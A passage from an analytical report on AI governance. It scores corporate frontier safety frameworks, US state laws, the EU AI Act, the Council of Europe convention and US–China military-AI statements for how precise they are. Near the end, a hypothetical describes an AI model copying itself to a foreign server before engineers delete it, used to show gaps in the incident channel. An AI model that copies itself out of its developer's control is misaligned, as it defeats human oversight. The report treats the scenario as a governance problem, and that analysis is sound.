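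The weak content of the published frameworks is a bigger problem than the missing ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Many companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

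These scores depend on a demanding standard, which Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, took from an earlier proposal. The scores also reflect what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The study avoids the problem of the demanding standard by also comparing companies with existing practice. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

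The gap between typical and best practice helps test one of the rival explanations for vagueness, that nobody yet knows enough about the technology to be precise. The best practices combined would score only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risks, so uncertainty probably does hold everyone back there. They would score 75 percent on governance (who decides and who checks the decision), but the median company scores 20 percent. Companies do not need to understand future AI models to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor. A veto cannot explain the gap either, since each company writes its framework alone. The more likely reason is that companies want to keep their options open.

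Later reviews reached similar conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by an international panel of experts, calls the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations currently use. But it finds that they typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, and that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them. Its predecessor, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

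Companies also keep changing the documents. Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, and some observers said the changes weakened it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no outside body could object or demand a justification. *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the list of changes to a second Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic revised that document's risk tiers or thresholds in March, June and July 2026, giving a short reason each time. When the July version was collected for the study, the three earlier versions were no longer on the document's website. Readers could learn that a threshold had changed but could not compare the old wording with the new. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a threshold that is poorly matched to the danger should be changed.

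### From pledges to state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The duty covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, including its rules for models that only staff use.

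New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report critical incidents. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

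California's duty to publish scores 5 on the precision checklist, compared with 3 for the Seoul pledge, because it has a numerical threshold and a fine. The Illinois audits would specify who checks compliance, the one remaining item on the checklist. The duties have become much stricter in under three years, and they are now binding.

The duty to follow the framework is much less precise, because it depends on how clearly the company wrote the framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law may even reward vagueness. A company that carries on past a measurable threshold risks a fine if it promised to pause there, but not if it only promised to "consider" pausing. *Silent Revision* interprets part of Anthropic's compliance framework as drafted with the Californian law in mind. Such drafting is to be expected once lawyers have to defend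 a document, and it fits the rival explanation that writers take more care over binding words.

It is less clear that the Seoul pledges caused these laws. The best evidence that they did is that the laws use the same method. Legislators told companies to write frameworks with thresholds and made those frameworks enforceable, when they could have written their own safety standards or required a licence. Stelling and colleagues say that legislation now draws on the frameworks. By the time California passed SB 53 in September 2025, most large American developers had a framework, so the law required little new paperwork and they had less reason to fight it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories for frameworks.

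Both an earlier California bill and the first company frameworks came before the Seoul summit, so California might well have passed something like SB 53 without it. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. The governor vetoed it that September, four months after the pledges, and then asked a group of experts for the report that shaped SB 53.

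The pledges probably helped by spreading the practice. They gave companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft a public deadline for writing a framework, which made it harder to argue a year later that the requirement was impractical. But Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute made the same pledge as OpenAI, and neither had published a framework by late 2025. The tightening happened in state legislatures, which decide by majority and can fine companies. The governments at the summits took no part in it, and their own texts were becoming looser over the same period.

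### Do declarations create only an appearance of governance?

Some critics think the summits do harm. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, compares repeated declarations to printing money. Each unenforced declaration lowers the value of the next, because companies and officials learn to expect no enforcement. The public sees leaders meeting and signing, and assumes that somebody is in charge. Campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles, and when they ask for a law, politicians can reply that work is already under way. Floridi calls this a "governance illusion" and thinks it can leave people worse off than an obvious absence of rules would.

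He does not reject all non-binding texts. Some prepare the way for law, as decades of voluntary data protection rules did in Europe, while others replace it. He suggests four signs that a text is preparatory: a review date, a timetable towards a binding instrument, specific tasks for identifiable actors, and some duty to monitor or report. He finds that none of the texts from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi is preparatory.

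Floridi's argument seems right for the governments' texts, and the Seoul thresholds are a good example. Ministers set themselves a deadline, it passed, and the Paris signatories did not have to explain what had happened to the proposals. Floridi argues that corporate commitments have the same problem, but the companies' Seoul pledges fit his argument less well. They named the companies and included a task with a date and a request for public reporting on what the companies did. They show at least two of his four signs, and binding laws with similar content followed.

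Defenders of the summits can also point to results that outlast the declarations. The Seoul ministers promised to support further scientific reports on AI risk, and the series has continued. Brookings notes that the American AI safety institute, since renamed, still convenes an international network of similar institutes. Csernatoni, who criticises the meetings as "pageantry", accepts that voluntary commitments play a crucial role while a technology is new.

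Floridi says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The state laws are not quite that evidence, because they are domestic and their main ideas predate Seoul, but they do count against his claim that such texts reduce the pressure for regulation. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed their laws while the summits were still under way, and the companies' promises gave them something specific to enforce. The declarations from Paris and New Delhi would have helped them much less. The companies' pledges changed in the same direction in New Delhi. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*, one of the two new commitments asks companies to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity.

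## The Council of Europe AI convention and the EU AI Act

In May 2024 European governments completed two AI texts that, unlike the summit declarations, create legal duties. On 17 May the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, adopted a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Four days later the governments of the European Union gave final approval to the AI Act, a law that applies directly in all 27 EU states. The two organisations are separate, but every EU state belongs to both.

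Many of the same governments were therefore writing about the same technology at the same time, under different rules. The Act is far more precise than the convention. But the rules were not the only difference. The United States helped negotiate the convention but not the Act, and the EU can enforce its laws in ways the Council of Europe cannot.

### Who could block the convention

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a representative from each member state, drafted the convention. The United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers without a vote. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated for the 27 EU states. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on interviews and finds that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks.

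The committee had to seek unanimity but could proceed without it. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) says such committees do not vote on substance. They make a unanimous recommendation or, if that proves impossible, a majority recommendation that records the dissenting opinions. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, then decides whether to open the treaty for signature. The Council of Europe's *Statutory Resolution (93) 27 of the Committee of Ministers* (1993) requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members to open it.

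If all 46 states voted, 31 votes would be enough, so the EU states needed only four others. No state had a formal veto. The convention was therefore negotiated with a vote in reserve, although the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes the outcome as a consensus among all 46 members. The United States had no vote, and its influence came from how much the others wanted its signature.

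### Private companies, draft by draft

Negotiators disagreed most over whether the treaty should cover private companies and whether it should cover national security.

| Version | Private companies | National security |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered, like public bodies | Could justify limits on some rights if "necessary and proportionate" |
| January 2023 | Covered, like public bodies | No specific exemption |
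| July 2023 | Not mentioned in the clause on scope | Exceptions only where existing law already allowed them |
| December 2023 | Three rival options | Four rival options |
| Final, May 2024 | Each party chooses how to address the risks | Exempt, with an "understanding" about human rights |

The committee's chair proposed the first version, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept this phrase, but the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped it six months later. That draft covered any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, which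 a government could read as either including or excluding companies.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) made the disagreement over companies public by listing three options for the treaty's scope. Option A covered everyone. Option B covered public bodies and asked governments to take "appropriate steps" on companies. Option C covered everyone but let governments address the risks from companies "progressively".

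The talks stalled in January 2024 over whether the treaty should cover private companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. They wanted it to cover companies only where a government opted in, while the EU wanted it to cover them unless a government opted out. According to Hoxtell, the American negotiators could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, because existing US law gave the administration little power over other companies' use of AI.

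Article 3 of the final treaty gives the United States most of what it asked for. Governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, governments must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether they will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Commission won the declaration requirement. Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in. Governments that do not opt in must still do something about these companies, but the treaty does not specify what, so the dispute over scope ended in a vague duty.

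Three signatories had declared their choice by October 2026, according to the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the treaty to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", but its declaration repeats the treaty's phrases and names no measures. Article 3 is meant to put different standards in writing, as the five governments in the example could have done, but it works only if the declarations are more specific than Ukraine's.

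### National security

Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that a government like China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services' use of AI. The EU states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually conceded.

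The limits on the exemption weakened even in the last few months of negotiation. One option in the December 2023 draft exempted activities that protected "essential" national security interests, "if" a government carried them out in line with international law and with respect for democratic institutions. The final version drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the draft option, a government that broke international law would lose the exemption, but a government can read the final phrase as only an assumption that it will behave lawfully.

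The 27 governments behind this exemption were a majority of the Council of Europe's members, so this was not a case of a lone objector forcing its terms on a majority. The AI Act contains a similar exemption, even though no single government could have vetoed the Act. The voting rule therefore seems to have made no difference on this point.

It is hard to verify who asked for each change. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) traced the published drafts and concluded that the level of protection fell, but noted that the governments' positions are confidential. Accounts of the bargaining therefore rely on interviews and leaks.

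### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and has 21 signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

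The convention enters into force at least three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026 Overheid.nl still listed only one ratification, so the convention cannot be in force in December 2026. No EU state has signed separately, so the three members will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU Council of Europe states that have signed.

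The concession on companies has achieved little so far. It helped secure the American signature, but signing alone does not bind a government to the treaty's obligations, and Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. The weaker clause still applies to every other party that joins.

### How the EU's governments vote

The AI Act needed the approval of the European Parliament and of the member governments, which vote in the Council of the European Union. The governments decide by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 55 percent of them (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the population, so the three largest countries cannot block one by themselves.

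The requirement for a fourth government mattered in November 2023, late in the negotiations. The Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products. France, Germany and Italy resisted, and in a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules.

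The three countries hold about 47 percent of the EU's population, well over the 35 percent needed to block, but they also needed a fourth government, from a country of any size, and did not have one. France could have held out alone until the duties were removed if the EU had required consensus. Instead, it had to keep two partners and find a third, and it faced a Parliament that could reject the whole law.

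Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The Act has binding duties for "general-purpose" models, the term that replaced "foundation models", and stricter ones for the most powerful. But France, Germany and Italy won concessions. A developer can use a code of practice to show that it complies, the stricter duties begin at a level of computing power that few models had then reached, and many open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

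France kept objecting into the new year. Germany then announced that it would support the deal. The other governments reported to have doubts were Italy and Austria. Together with France, these countries have only about 30 percent of the EU's population, too little to block the deal. On 2 February 2024, all 27 governments approved the text.

The final approval was unanimous, but France did not bargain like a government with a veto. In the example of the five governments, an objector accepts more as it becomes surer that the others will go ahead without it. By February France could be almost certain that the others would, and voting no would have lost it goodwill without changing the law. Alternatively, the December concessions may have satisfied France, and its later objections may have been mostly for show. Either way, by then France could hope at most to influence how the EU applied the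 Act.

### The wording compared

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a tenth of the threshold in California's law. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

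A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and then "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

| Question | Convention: private companies | Act: notify the Commission | Act: reduce systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
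| Who must act? | Each party (1) | The model's developer (1) | The model's developer (1) |
| What must they do? | "Address risks and impacts" (0) | Send a notification (1) | "Assess and mitigate" the risks (0) |
| Above what threshold? | "Potential to interfere" with human rights (0) | 10^25 operations (1) | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission (1) |
| By when? | No date (0) | Within two weeks (1) | Since August 2025; August 2027 for older models (1) |
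| Who checks? | Other parties receive reports but need not judge them (0) | The Commission (1) | The Commission (1) |
| What follows a breach? | No agreed penalty (0) | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (1) | The same fine (1) |
| Score | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The duty to notify gets full marks partly because it requires so little. The duty to reduce systemic risk requires more, and it loses a point on the most important question, which is what the developer has to do.

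In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission proposed banning social scoring, in which an authority rates people's behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated parts of life. The zero draft of the convention copied much of this wording. The Act still contains the ban, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

The ban had disappeared from the convention by the second draft. Under the July 2023 draft, governments were to set up "mechanisms for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses, while the final treaty only obliges them to assess whether they need one. The July draft also dropped the right to have a human review certain decisions made with AI, replacing it with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under existing law.

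These changes are good evidence that the two processes treated firm wording differently, but weaker evidence about the role of a veto. The social scoring ban disappeared before the committee began its first reading of the revised draft, so the chair may have removed it to avoid an open argument.

### How the Code of Practice filled the gaps

The Act left several important terms vague. It did not list the systemic risks that developers must examine, and it required them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to provide "adequate" cybersecurity. But it also set up a procedure for settling such questions through a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote the Code, taking comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. They published it on 10 July 2025, two months late.

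The Code lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

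Under the Commission's guidelines, published the same month, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

The Code still lets developers decide how much risk is too much. They must define levels of risk and explain why they consider a model's risk acceptable, but no common limit applies. The companies' Seoul pledges also lacked a common limit, but under the Act, the Commission can ask for the documents and challenge a weak justification.

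France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of binding duties, but the Act imposes binding duties and the code explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove in some other way that it does. The convention, by contrast, places no duties on a government that refuses to sign it.

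Within 14 months of the Act's final approval, some of its loosest wording had become much more exact. Governments did not have to renegotiate anything because they had delegated the details in advance. They and the Commission only had to judge whether the finished Code was adequate.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has also loosened the Act. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help the police, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

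The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

The delay weakened the Act but did not make it vaguer, because the new dates are as exact as the old ones. The high-risk duties would have taken effect automatically on the original date, so the EU had to act publicly to delay them. The Commission had to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and the national governments had to pass it. The ministers at Seoul, by contrast, could let their deadline for risk thresholds pass without comment.

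Majority voting made this easier. No single government could block the Act in 2024 or the delay in 2026. Under a consensus rule, one government that preferred the original date could have kept it by blocking the change. Hovi and Sprinz stress this protective effect.

### How much the voting rule explains

Comparing the two texts helps rule out some rival explanations for vagueness. Governments wrote both as binding law, so caution about legal force cannot explain why only the convention is so vague. Uncertainty about the technology cannot explain it either, because the EU's governments agreed on a threshold for frontier models in the same months they were negotiating the convention.

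However, the EU differs from the Council of Europe in more than its voting rule. The Commission drafts EU laws, and in 2021 it started from detailed rules on product safety. The Council of Europe's preparatory committee had already suggested a framework convention in 2020. According to Stoyanova, the committee reasoned that detailed duties might be premature, that governments would be more willing to join a framework convention, and that rigid rules might hold back innovation. The EU also has a single market, in which companies want one clear rule instead of 27 national ones, and a court that can settle what a rule means. These features would favour precise wording even if every government had a veto.

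EU tax law suggests that a veto does not always lead to vague law. Governments must agree on it unanimously, and Hungary held up a directive on minimum corporate tax for months in 2022. The directive they adopted still sets an exact rate of 15 percent for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. This is an imperfect test, because most of the governments had already accepted those numbers in wider international talks.

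The two AI texts also influenced each other. The Commission slowed the convention talks in 2022 until it had a mandate, and it wanted nothing in the treaty to conflict with the Act. Hoxtell found that EU officials expected compliance with the Act to satisfy the treaty. They lost little by accepting looser wording, and many EU governments, including France and Germany, cared more about attracting signatures than about making the treaty ambitious. Without the Act, they might have fought harder for a strict treaty.

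The consequences of losing a vote probably matter as much as the voting rule. If France had voted against the AI Act and lost, the Act would still have applied in France. The Council of Europe's members could perhaps have found 31 votes for a treaty that covered companies, but the United Kingdom and the United States could then have declined to join it. The option of calling a vote therefore gave the majority little power over governments whose signatures it wanted.

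The American negotiators kept US companies largely outside the convention but could not do the same with the Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic must comply with the Act to offer their models in the EU, although the US government had no vote on it.

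## Military AI declarations and US–China statements

The governments that drafted the Council of Europe convention softened it partly to get the United States to sign. Two groups of texts on military AI seem to avoid this problem. In February 2026, 35 governments endorsed a declaration that neither the United States nor China supported, and since 2024 the United States and China have made statements on AI without other governments. If wording becomes vague because drafters must satisfy too many parties, both groups of texts should be fairly specific.

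The coalition's text is a little more concrete than its predecessors. The US–China statements are as vague as much of what larger groups have adopted, even though the two governments agreed on exact figures for trade.

### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. As at the civilian AI summits, the host publishes a non-binding document and governments choose whether to endorse it, so no government has a veto. About 60 countries endorsed the "Call to Action" in The Hague, and about 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The United States endorsed both. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that China endorsed only the first. At the third summit,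 in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed "Pathways to Action", and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The documents became more concrete over time. In The Hague, governments called for militaries to use AI responsibly and in line with international law, and invited one another to write national strategies. In Seoul, they added that people remain accountable for what military AI does and cannot pass that responsibility to a machine. Hiebert describes the A Coruña text as an attempt to put the ideas from the first two summits into practice. Its signatories supported risk assessments, robust testing, training for operators and clear chains of command. They also encouraged one another to share information about national oversight, but only where consistent with national security.

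An outsider would still find it hard to catch a government breaking any of these commitments. Governments have not agreed on a minimum standard for robust testing, and few people outside a military would see the results. Horowitz and Kahn say the summit documents typically contain common-sense commitments, such as using AI in ways that comply with the laws of war. Such commitments are shallow because governments already have to obey those laws.

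In September 2025, a commission of experts that advised the summits went further, recommending that no AI program ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike and that governments set up a permanent forum on military AI. Hiebert reports that the A Coruña text drew on the commission's work, but lists the bar on nuclear strikes among the experts' recommendations.

The loss of signatories probably did not cause the extra detail. Spain offered its text to every government at the summit, and 35 accepted it. A better test would be a text that 35 governments negotiated among themselves, knowing that the United States and China would not join. Horowitz and Kahn recommend something close to this. They want middle powers to continue the summits and invite the United States and China, without worrying about how much those two countries participate.

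The more practical text may also have deterred some governments. Horowitz and Kahn instead argue that many governments are reluctant to sign principles a great power might oppose because they are no longer sure of their relationship with Washington. If so, the two powers reduced support for the text without needing a veto.

### A declaration with one author

The United States also wrote its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and opened it to other governments. Because the United States controlled the draft, no other government could block any of the wording. It announced the declaration at The Hague summit in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it.

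The declaration is more detailed than the Call to Action from the same year. Governments that endorse it say their militaries should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, train personnel not to trust it too readily, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Inspectors could check whether a system can be deactivated, but the declaration does not provide for any. Every measure is also worded with "should", and several depend on what is "appropriate".

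The February version also included a statement that humans should stay in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. The United States deleted this before publishing the November version, perhaps because most of the governments it hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons. The United States had already made the same commitment with France and the United Kingdom in 2022, so the deletion did not release it from anything. The deletion shows that a government seeking signatures for its own text may drop a sentence even when no other government has a veto.

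### One commitment in several versions

Human control of nuclear weapons is useful for comparing texts because governments have written about it in groups of very different sizes.

| Text | Who accepted it | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| American declaration, February 2023 | The United States | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| American declaration, November 2023 | More than 50 states | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons |
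| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states, with the US but not China | The same actions as in February 2023 |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The US and China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| UN committee resolution, November 2025 | 115 states, with the US and Russia against | The use of nuclear weapons |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement after meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government's account included the same point.

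The difference between "informing" a decision and making one matters in practice. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and reports incoming missiles. A president with ten minutes to respond and no other source of information orders a launch. A human has made the decision, so both governments could say they had kept to the Lima statement. Under the Seoul wording, critics could object that no human was involved in producing the warning.

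The US–China text is narrower than the Seoul text, which about 60 countries endorsed. China declined the Seoul text in September 2024 and accepted the smaller commitment two months later, as the law of the least ambitious programme would predict. However, the Seoul text covers much more than nuclear weapons, and China may have objected to another part of it.

The American vote against the UN resolution a year later is harder to explain by wording, since the United States had already affirmed human control in Lima. By the time of the vote, the country had a new president, whose administration opposed the UN's role in AI.

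### The September 2026 agreement

Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They did not publish a joint text on either. The White House described the agreement in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China described it in a one-page statement, which Wu (2026) calls "light on details" in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

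The Americans called the channel a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House announced that both countries had agreed to use his term. But the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

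The difference is harmless if the two terms mean the same thing, but many researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. A future American official who adopted that meaning would take the channel to cover only extreme cases, while China could expect to hear about a failure in an ordinary model.

The channel has larger gaps. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, later said that either side should be able to send quick warnings about its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would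 happen after a warning.

Suppose an American model copies itself from a company's computers to a server abroad, and engineers delete the copy within an hour. The agreement does not settle whether the United States should tell China, or whether it could wait a month. Warning China would also reveal something about what American models can do and how American companies lose control of them. This gives both governments a reason to keep the duty to warn vague.

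### Three accounts of November

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

Bessent gave the most specific account in a CNBC interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

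These versions set different limits. A drone's choice to attack one truck is a military decision but not a major operation, so the first version would require a human to take part, while the last might allow the drone to act alone. None of them defines "involved", which could mean that an officer approves each target or only that an officer approved the whole campaign a week earlier.

Trump gave a broader account, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he had said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants only the two countries to write the rules.

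The Chinese accounts do not mention military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This would cover both civilian and military systems, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's own view. In the longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Trump names superintelligence as an area for cooperation. The only agreement that report records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

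| Subject | American accounts | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Next round of the dialogue | "By November 2026" | "In November" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Humans and military AI | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Not mentioned |
| AI safety in general | Trump said they agreed to set rules together | Xi called for communication and coordination |

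The leaders could have put the military point in writing in the joint declaration they issued the same day with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists points from it that include UN reform, fuel supplies and the danger of nuclear war, but nothing on AI. Nine days after the declaration, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the military commitment would work. Until China confirms the commitment, it is unclear whether the two countries share one and what it means.

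### The November dialogue

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue took place in November as planned. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that officials had already discussed AI before the Washington summit, which is why both governments spoke of a "next" round. But Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson would not say when that round would take place or whether senior officials would attend.

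On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have published any results by early December, though officials may have met in private. The Americans could also count the leaders' meeting as the promised "exchange". Yonhap took the word to mean the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Because "exchange" could mean either talks between officials or a leaders' meeting, even a commitment with a deadline is hard to check.

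### The precision checklist

The table scores the American wording of three commitments, since it is the more detailed.

| Question | Nuclear decisions, 2024 | Incident channel, September 2026 | Military AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The US and China (1) | The US and China (1) | The US and China (1) |
| What must they do? | Keep "human control", undefined (0) | Set up a communication channel (1) | Keep a human "involved" (0) |
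| Above what threshold? | Decisions to use nuclear weapons (1) | "Incidents", undefined (0) | "Any" decisions or only "major" ones (0) |
| By when? | No date (0) | No date (0) | No date (0) |
| Who checks? | Nobody (0) | Nobody (0) | Nobody (0) |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing (0) | Nothing (0) | Nothing (0) |
| Score | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The November mandate on autonomous weapons, which 128 parties adopted by consensus, scored 3. Comparing it with the statements on nuclear weapons and military AI is slightly unfair, because the mandate mostly schedules further talks, while the statements concern how governments fight. But the incident channel, which is also procedural, has no date.

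### Coal and AI at the same summit

The United States and China can make exact commitments when they want to. In September the White House announced that China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The two sides also agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027. Each government had a veto over both coal and AI, so the number of vetoes cannot explain why the coal commitment has a figure and the AI commitment refers only to "incidents".

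Part of the reason may be that human control, unlike coal, can't be measured in units. But reporting deadlines can be, and the United States and China could have borrowed one from the California or New York law. Uncertainty about the technology might excuse the missing definition of an incident, but it does not explain why nobody has named a point of contact.

The US–China statements count against the idea that more parties make a text vaguer. A defender of the veto explanation can reply that each party still holds a veto, and that one reluctant party is enough to make a text vague, as in the example of the five governments. The statements are consistent with this reply, and both governments may be reluctant. Trump said in September that he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on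 AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

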